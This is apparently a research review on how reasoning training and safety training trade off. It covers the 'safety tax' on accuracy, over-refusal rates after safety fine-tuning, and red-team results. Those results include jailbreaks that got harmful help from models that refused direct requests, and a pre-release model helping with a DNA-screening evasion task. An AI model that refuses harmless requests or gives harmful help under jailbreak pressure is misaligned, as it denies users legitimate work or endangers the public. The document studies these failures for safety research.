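| Keeping an answer when a user objects | Down | Post-training, from SFT onward | Yao and colleagues |
| Cheese preference | Mostly kept | Reinforcement learning, with or without an opposing reward | Khursheed and colleagues |
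| Pro-America preference | Often down | Reinforcement learning, with or without an opposing reward | Khursheed and colleagues |
| Broad beneficial traits | Down, but less than in a model without reinforcement learning | Harmful fine-tuning | Jagadeesh and colleagues |

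## What is the safety tax, and is it unavoidable?

If reasoning training weakens a model's refusals, its developers can add more safety training afterwards. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that this can make the model worse at math and science, a loss they named the safety tax. In 2021, before reasoning models, Askell and colleagues studied an "alignment tax", the possibility that safety training makes a model less capable.

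People also use "safety tax" loosely for the opposite loss, refusal erosion, in which a model loses safety during reasoning training. Evidence for one loss is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### The original measurement

Huang and colleagues started with s1.1-32B, which learned to reason by SFT on worked solutions. They then used SFT again to update all the model's weights, with five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. They tried two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, each response has a one-line chain of thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The other was a sample from SafeChain, which Jiang and colleagues released with their tests of reasoning length. Its responses contain long reasoning about the request, followed by a refusal.

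The table shows accuracy on three reasoning tests and the share of 1,000 BeaverTails requests that received a harmful answer. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME24 (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH500 (%) | Average (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
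| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by 30.9 points and left the model worse at these tests than the chat model it came from. SafeChain removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points.

Two other 32B models, DeepSeek's distilled model and LIMO, each lost about 15 points on GPQA after training on DirectRefusal. After training on SafeChain, the distilled model lost only one point, or two questions out of 198, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A model can also lose accuracy without becoming safer. LIMO lost 8 points after training on SafeChain, and its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

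Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. They added that the result might not hold if the safety training used reinforcement learning.

### A formal definition

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax as a difference in reasoning performance. Let $J_r(\theta)$ be a model's average score on harmless reasoning problems, $\theta_0$ its weights before safety training and $\theta$ its weights afterwards. The change is $J_r(\theta) - J_r(\theta_0)$, and there is a tax only if it is negative:

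$$T_r = \max\big(0,\; J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta)\big)$$

The formula doesn't measure how much safety the training added, so a training run that changes nothing has a safety tax of zero. It also counts losses but not gains, so random variation between test runs looks like a small tax on average. The choice of baseline can hide a real loss, because many safety datasets include harmless problems that may raise accuracy by themselves. A fairer comparison would train a second copy of the model on the same harmless problems but no safety data.

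Sun and colleagues also derive when a tax should appear. Let $g_s$ be the direction in which a small change to the weights improves safety fastest, and $g_r$ the same for reasoning. A small step of size $\eta$ along $g_s$ changes reasoning performance by about

$$\eta\,\langle g_s, g_r \rangle$$

If the two directions conflict, their inner product is negative and a step toward safety makes reasoning worse. The inner product is the same in either order, so a step toward better reasoning from the same weights would also reduce safety. This is some reason to expect a safety tax wherever there is refusal erosion. But the two kinds of training happen at different weights, take many steps and use particular datasets that may not follow either direction closely. We therefore can't tell from Huang and colleagues' results whether RLVR erodes refusal, especially since their experiment involved no reinforcement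 learning. In practice, if developers can avoid the tax, they can repair eroded refusals without losing much reasoning ability.

### Safety data in another model's words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, attribute the safety tax to a mismatch between the safety data and the model's own way of writing, since other models or people usually write the safe responses. This applies the on-policy argument about forgetting to safety training.

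To test it, they had s1.1-7B rewrite the safety data in its own words before training on it. If a rewrite was too long or commented on the rewriting task, they used the original text instead. They used three datasets: DirectRefusal, the 1,000 policy-based examples from *STAR-1* (2025), and R1-ACT, whose responses follow a fixed three-step structure. All training was SFT. In the table, accuracy is averaged over four reasoning tests, and safety over three sets of harmful requests.

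| Safety data | Accuracy, original text (%) | Accuracy, rewritten (%) | Safe responses, original text (%) | Safe responses, rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | – | 38.3 | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting removed most of the tax for DirectRefusal and more than half of it for R1-ACT, with little loss of safety. In a separate test with 600 DirectRefusal examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten.

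Mismatch may not be the whole reason, because the two datasets that improved most have fixed templates, and rewriting breaks up those templates as well as making the text more familiar. STAR-1's responses vary more, and rewriting them recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 lost points. Xie and colleagues also show that accuracy falls as a model's solutions to math problems become less similar to the ones it wrote before safety training. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model that gets worse at math will write different solutions whatever made it worse.

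Some of the measured tax may also reflect misplaced refusals and strict scoring rather than lost ability. Xie and colleagues attribute the low similarity on math problems partly to safety templates that the models kept repeating. If so, some wrong answers were refusals. The scoring may also penalize unfamiliar answer formats. It gave Qwen's 7B chat model 19.2% on MATH500, while Cho and colleagues measured 77.2% for the same model.

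Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, provide a cleaner test of mismatch. They told each model that a harmful prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, kept the responses that a safety classifier accepted, and trained the model on those without the instruction. Their theory adds a second term to the minimum distance from *RL's Razor*, with "safe" in place of "correct". If the original model $p$ gives an acceptable response with probability $\alpha$, and $p^+$ is the model's own distribution over acceptable responses, then any other distribution $r$ over acceptable responses has a distance of

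$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\ln \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^+)$$

The first term is tiny on harmless prompts (0.01 when $\alpha = 0.99$). The second term is the increase from using text from another source, and it is zero only if $r = p^+$.

Lee and colleagues trained two models of similar size on each other's safety data. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy when trained on text from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, compared with 0.5 points when trained on text it had generated itself. The distilled model is the weaker reasoner, but imitating it can't fully explain the larger drop, because Qwen3-1.7B ended up about 11 points below that model.

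Yet training on text unlike a model's own doesn't always lower its accuracy. By Lee and colleagues' measure, the STAR-1 data was far less predictable to Qwen3-1.7B than its own safety data, but training on STAR-1 left the model's accuracy almost unchanged (64.9% before, 65.0% after).

### The same refusals with a smaller update

How the training changes the weights matters as well. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three of DeepSeek's distilled models on DirectRefusal, the data behind the largest losses. They compared ordinary SFT, which updates every weight, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds a restricted change:

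$$W' = W + \frac{a}{k}\,BA$$

Here $B$ has $k$ columns, $A$ has $k$ rows, and $a$ scales the change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary training can change 16.8 million numbers independently, while LoRA with $k = 1$ trains only 8,192.

Ordinary SFT made the models much safer but worse at reasoning. LoRA with $k = 1$ made them about as safe and kept their accuracy close to the original, with slight drops for the 14B model on coding and the 8B model on AIME24. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that refusing takes only a simple change to the weights, while ordinary SFT also makes many unnecessary changes that interfere with reasoning. In the 14B model, the weight changes from ordinary SFT had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers.

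So neither foreign text nor a fixed template has to cause a large safety tax. Lee and colleagues also used LoRA throughout, and DirectRefusal changed their seven models' average accuracy by between −4.7 and +1.9 points, whereas s1.1-32B lost 30.9 points.

A small update can also leave a model's safety unchanged. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal with a compressed form of LoRA, the model's accuracy held at 58.0%, but its three safety scores did not change at all. When trained on the rewritten data with the same settings, the model gave safe responses 98.7% of the time and its accuracy rose slightly, to 59.2%.

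### Safety training by reinforcement learning

If the tax came from reasoning itself, safety training by reinforcement learning should cause it too. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained two models on the STAR-1 prompts, once with SFT on the STAR-1 responses and once with reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scored the responses each model generated. The reasoning column averages their results on GPQA, MATH500, AIME24 and AIME25.

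| Model | Safety training | Safety score, AIR-Bench (0–1) | Reasoning average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B | None | 0.26 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B | SFT | 0.59 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B | Reinforcement learning | 0.66 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.40 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 0.51 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | 0.58 | 68.5 |

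Reinforcement learning improved safety the most and did not lower accuracy on average, though Qwen3-8B lost 1.2 points on GPQA. SFT on STAR-1 did not lower average accuracy either, although Jia and colleagues present the preserved accuracy as an advantage of reinforcement learning over SFT. Their SFT learning rate was a tenth of the one that Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues used. SFT on another safety dataset, R2D-R1, lowered accuracy by 3.9 points in the distilled model and 7.8 in Qwen3-8B, so the choice of data mattered more than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning.

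Reinforcement learning doesn't always avoid the tax. When Sun and colleagues trained three of DeepSeek's distilled models with ordinary GRPO and a single safety reward, average scores on math, coding and knowledge tests fell by 0.9 to 3.8 points. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results for ordinary GRPO and better results for Beacon, a modified version that adds supervised examples of safe responses, uses separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, and applies the KL penalty only to harmless prompts. The safety error in the table averages the harmful-answer rates on three tests with the over-refusal rate on XSTest, so lower is better.

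| Model | Safety error: before, GRPO, Beacon (%) | Reasoning accuracy: before, GRPO, Beacon (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6, 24.9, 1.7 | 74.5, 75.7, 78.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6, 15.5, 1.9 | 76.1, 78.1, 80.6 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 7B | 43.7, 24.7, 16.3 | 69.2, 67.5, 70.5 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 8B | 39.1, 16.1, 6.3 | 67.7, 63.3, 67.9 |

Beacon improved safety more than ordinary GRPO did in every model without lowering average accuracy, which is evidence against a real trade-off between the two. The GRPO results alone do suggest a trade-off. Only the distilled models lost accuracy, and their safety improved most, while Qwen3-4B kept its accuracy but became no safer overall.

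Ordinary GRPO may have taught some models so little because many groups of attempts were entirely unsafe and so provided no signal. If a model responds safely to a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts contains both safe and unsafe responses is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

For $p = 0.05$ and $G = 8$, this is only 34%.

Sun and colleagues tested the conflict between safety and reasoning more directly. They trained on both kinds of problem at once, and whenever the two directions conflicted, they removed the part of the safety update that opposed reasoning:

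$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r \rangle}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

The correction removed the part that harms reasoning without making the distilled 7B model less safe, which suggests that safety doesn't depend on that part. Safe responses on WildJailbreak rose from 97.2% to 98.4% with the correction, and MATH500 accuracy rose from 90.6% to 93.1%. But the corrected model still scored lower than the original on LiveCodeBench, a coding test (33.7% against 39.8%), so the paper's claim to have effectively eliminated the tax is too strong.

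### The cost in over-refusal

A model can keep its math scores and still become less useful by refusing harmless requests. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B refused 1.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts. A version trained with STAR-1 refused 36.4%, and one trained with SafePath, which teaches the model to begin its reasoning with a short safety reminder, refused 41.2%.

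Other studies disagree about how much over-refusal safety training causes. For the same base model, Lee and colleagues measured over-refusal of only 2.4% after STAR-1 and 0% after SafePath. But their STAR-1 model still gave harmful answers to 47.9% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with about 1% for Sun and colleagues' STAR-1 version of the 7B model. Sun and colleagues also found that STAR-1 training raised over-refusal on XSTest from 3% to 30%. The low figures from Lee and colleagues may therefore reflect weak safety training. Scoring also differs, since *STAR-1* counts a partial refusal as half a refusal.

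*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests that models over-refuse because safety data pairs harmful requests with refusals, and a model can learn to associate refusal with harmless wording in those requests. Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones should weaken the association. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, this cut average over-refusal on three tests from 47.7% to 22.3%, while safe responses fell only from 99.0% to 96.1%. The original model's over-refusal rate was 4.7%, though, so most of the remaining over-refusal still came from safety training. Beacon did better on XSTest, with over-refusal rates of 0.4% to 1.2%. Ordinary GRPO had raised the distilled 8B model's rate from 0.4% to 25.6%.

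### How much of the tax comes from reasoning itself

The largest safety taxes come from particular methods. Training on the same DirectRefusal examples can lower a model's reasoning score by 30 points or hardly at all, depending on who writes the text and how the training changes the weights. A model can also be good at both reasoning and refusing. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest, two gpt-oss models and one from Qwen, were all reasoning models.

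A smaller tax may still be unavoidable. Yan and colleagues found that some neurons support both refusal and math, which is a reason to expect some interference between the two. Losses of a point or two are also hard to detect with tests as small as AIME24, where one problem is worth 3.3 points. Several of the methods that kept or raised accuracy also trained on harmless prompts, and this training may have offset a loss instead of preventing it.

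There is also very little evidence on models that learned to reason by reinforcement learning. The s1.1, LIMO and distilled DeepSeek models all learned by SFT, as did the smaller Qwen3 models, which learned from larger ones. The main exception is the full DeepSeek-R1, which Sun and colleagues trained with their method. On a test of reasoning safety, it then gave safe answers 98.8% of the time, up from 94.6%, while its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. But MMLU is a knowledge test, so its score is weak evidence of how the model would do on the hard math and coding that reinforcement learning is meant to improve.

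## Do the leading reasoning models of 2026 still refuse?

If reasoning training inevitably destroyed refusal, the models with the most reasoning training should refuse the least. The leading commercial models are the obvious place to check. OpenAI trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning and tests their refusals with its filters switched off, so the results reflect the models' own behavior.

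GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, still refuses. OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risks, ran a pre-release version through a test that asks an agent to get around the screening of DNA orders. With OpenAI's biological filters off, the model refused every request (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

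One reasoning model that still refuses harmful requests is enough to show that reasoning training doesn't inevitably erode refusal, but the training may still tend to erode it, leaving developers to restore it.

### Plain requests

In a wider audit, Latif and colleagues compared commercial models with small open ones, using the same harmful requests and judge as in their Olmo 3 tests. The table shows the share of final answers that were unsafe.

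| Models | AILuminate (%) | SORRY-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three large commercial models | 2.5–4.3 | 3.4–5.5 |
| Three small chat models (Qwen2.5 and Llama) | 10.8–21.8 | 5.7–19.3 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 18.3 | 14.5 |
| Two 1.5B reasoning models | 54.5–55.2 | 53.6–58.2 |

The two smallest reasoning models gave unsafe answers more than ten times as often as the commercial ones. The gap can't be attributed to reasoning training, because the groups also differ in size and in how much safety training their developers could afford. The audit queried the commercial models through their providers' services, so filters may also have blocked some requests. VibeThinker gave unsafe answers less often than one of the chat models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, although VibeThinker left many requests without a final answer.

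Large open models now refuse most plain harmful requests as well. Ubicloud, a cloud company, compared Claude with three open models: Kimi, Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Three of the four refused 96 to 99% of HarmBench prompts. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse overall, averaging 78.9 across five measures, compared with 93.6 for Nemotron. Ubicloud warns buyers not to rely only on these familiar benchmarks, on which the best open models look about as safe as Claude.

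### Refusals by the model and blocks by the filter

In December 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index covering 56 models. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes five tests, four of them adapted from public benchmarks. The company wrote the fifth, which checks whether models still refuse under common jailbreak techniques. Each model's score combines its refusal rate on harmful requests with its compliance rate on harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. The refusal rate counts for more, but a model that refused everything would not get the top score.

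The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as cyberattacks, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and privacy, where it depends on context. This makes the scores easier to defend but less sensitive to the erosion of safety training. In Lu and colleagues' DPO runs, refusals of less obvious harm fell most, and a model could lose many of these refusals and still score well on the index.

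Comparisons between closed and open models can also mislead. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open models locally without safety filters. This shows what a determined user could get from each product, but filters can make the closed models look safer than they are, as in DeepSeek's own comparisons. The index also examines whether a refusal came from the model or from the provider's interface, which matters because only refusals by the model are evidence about its training.

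Filters can make a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, refused only 59% of OpenAI's cyberattack jailbreaks. Yet its safeguards withstood a July 2026 test by the research organization FAR.AI, which measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5's safeguards also withstood the test, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. The two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol used different attacks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but filters probably account for part of the difference. OpenAI had put much of its effort for GPT-5.6 into them, including classifiers that read the model's internal activity.

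### How developers build safety into reasoning training

OpenAI's first safety training method for its reasoning models was deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues introduced in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). They began with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without safety data. They gave it prompts and the relevant written safety rules, so that its chain of thought discussed the rules before it answered. A second model scored the responses against the rules. The team then used the best responses for supervised fine-tuning, with the rules removed from the prompts so that the model had to learn them instead of reading them each time. Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards from a judge that could see the rules.

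The paper reported that deliberative alignment made models harder to jailbreak and also less likely to refuse harmless requests. Because of this result, Latif and colleagues distinguish the ability to reason, which math training supplies, from reasoning directed at safety, which deliberative alignment trains.

A model trained in this order, as DeepSeek-R1 was, has no earlier refusals for reasoning training to erode. Its final refusal rate mostly reflects what the developer added later.

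Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, rewards a model for being as helpful as it can within the safety rules, and judges its answer rather than the user's apparent intent. Earlier safety training taught models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that this works badly when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, and who might be planning a holiday show or building a bomb. Under safe-completion training, a general explanation might be acceptable where detailed instructions would not.

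OpenAI compared GPT-5's reasoning version with o3, an earlier reasoning model trained to refuse. It reported that GPT-5 gave safer answers, especially to questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses, failed less severely when it did go wrong, and was much more helpful overall. The two models differed in many other ways, but OpenAI says controlled internal experiments gave the same results. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and was also more helpful on legitimate ones.

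Safe completion makes refusal erosion harder to measure. A model trained this way may replace a refusal with a harmless partial answer, which lowers its refusal rate without making it more dangerous. Counting refusal phrases, as Lu and colleagues did, would make this change look like a loss of safety. For difficult conversations modeled on real use, OpenAI mainly measures how often responses stay within its safety rules, though it still reports refusal rates for jailbreaks.

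None of these results shows that reinforcement learning left refusal intact. A finished model's refusal rate reflects both what reasoning training eroded and what safety training added. A model that starts and ends at 95% may have lost nothing, or lost 40 points and regained them, and outsiders can measure only the final rate. OpenAI says that its alignment work on Astra ran from the choice of pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning, so even the company may be unable to compare the model cleanly before and after safety training. A proper test would need checkpoints from inside the training run, such as those the Allen Institute released for Olmo 3, but the leading developers don't publish them.

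### Refusal under attack

A model that reliably refuses plain requests can still be seriously vulnerable to attack. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests involving weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but under attack it gave harmful help 98 to 100% of the time in every area. One of the attacks was already public and had worked on an earlier DeepSeek model.

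DeepSeek's models therefore seem to have improved at the easier task of answering plain questions safely. R1 gave unsafe responses to about a quarter of such questions in the company's own 2025 tests, though those tests also covered milder harms. Resistance to jailbreaks has not obviously improved. Struppek and colleagues also found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the loss of ability that the StrongREJECT paper found in jailbroken models offers little protection here.

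Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open model, shows almost the same pattern. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests and up to 99.4% under attack. Three of the four models in Ubicloud's comparison had resisted every jailbreak in a standard collection, but those were stored prompts from two well-known attack methods, which developers have had plenty of time to train against.

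Neither test shows that reasoning training caused these failures, because neither includes a version of the same model from before its reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's V3, which doesn't produce a long chain of thought, was also easy to jailbreak. The results fit the view that refusal training can be shallow.

Closed models usually do better, but they aren't secure either. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, the figure was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. Gemini's figure for biological weapons was 6.2%.

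These rates are for a single attempt, and attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be 51% at a rate of 1.4% and 95% at a rate of 5.7%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a safeguard that stops one version of an attack will probably stop the next. That lowers the true figure, but an attacker who learns from failures raises it. A provider may also notice the attempts and close the account, but nobody can do that when an open model is running on a private computer.

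*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes four covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all refused at first but later gave information that the office judged viable for planning an attack. Four tests are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that a model can refuse at first and still comply later in the conversation.

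Refusal in conversation is also weak evidence of how a model behaves when it acts by itself. Whitehead (2026) reports large differences in safety among leading models working as autonomous agents, with open models doing worst, in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

### Gains and losses between versions

GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the cyberattack jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI reports that Astra matched or beat its predecessor across its safety tests. If more reasoning training steadily wore refusal down, the newer model should have refused less. OpenAI credits the increase to new training against jailbreaks, so it was a deliberate repair or improvement, not a by-product of better reasoning.

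The size of the gain may be misleading. For the fixed jailbreak tests in Astra's system card, OpenAI had other models write prompts to break earlier GPT models. Suppose two equally robust models each fail on an independent, random 10% of attacks. If a tester keeps only the attacks that broke the first model, the first will refuse none of them and the second will refuse about 90%. OpenAI acknowledges that its older models score low partly for this reason. If the cyberattack test used similar prompts, some of the 32-point gain comes from how the company chose them.

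Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. This makes it less likely that Astra did well only because it had learned one attacker's habits, but the older models are still at a disadvantage. A test with attackers that adapt over several messages gives a better comparison. A model passes that test only if it avoids giving harmful help in every attempt, and Astra again did better than earlier models.

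Astra's success rate at ignoring malicious instructions planted in web pages and documents also rose, from 96.23% to 99.79%. Like OpenAI's similar tests of o1, this doesn't measure refusal.

Progress has been uneven. OpenAI found in its tests of GPT-5.2 that the Thinking version resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor, while the faster Instant version did worse than its own. OpenAI attributed some of the Instant version's errors to faulty grading, but others looked like a real decline on requests for help with illegal activity. This pattern is the opposite of what the strong claim predicts, because the version built for longer reasoning is the one that improved.

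Safety losses also appeared in a flagship reasoning model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI saw resistance to jailbreaks fall in both GPT-6.2 models and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Before release, SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its biological filters off. It refused only 2.1% of requests on the DNA-screening test, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. In some cases, it replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and then helped with the rest of the task. This somewhat resembles a safe completion, but SecureBio points out that the same help could work for a dangerous sequence.

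SecureBio reported the problem on October 30. OpenAI sent updated versions on November 6, and the one with the filters off refused every request. Versions with all of OpenAI's safeguards on had refused every request throughout, so someone testing only the finished product would have missed the problem.

SecureBio says that the versions it tested shared the same underlying checkpoint and differed in their safeguards. The missing refusals may therefore have come from the way OpenAI set up the early version rather than from reinforcement learning.
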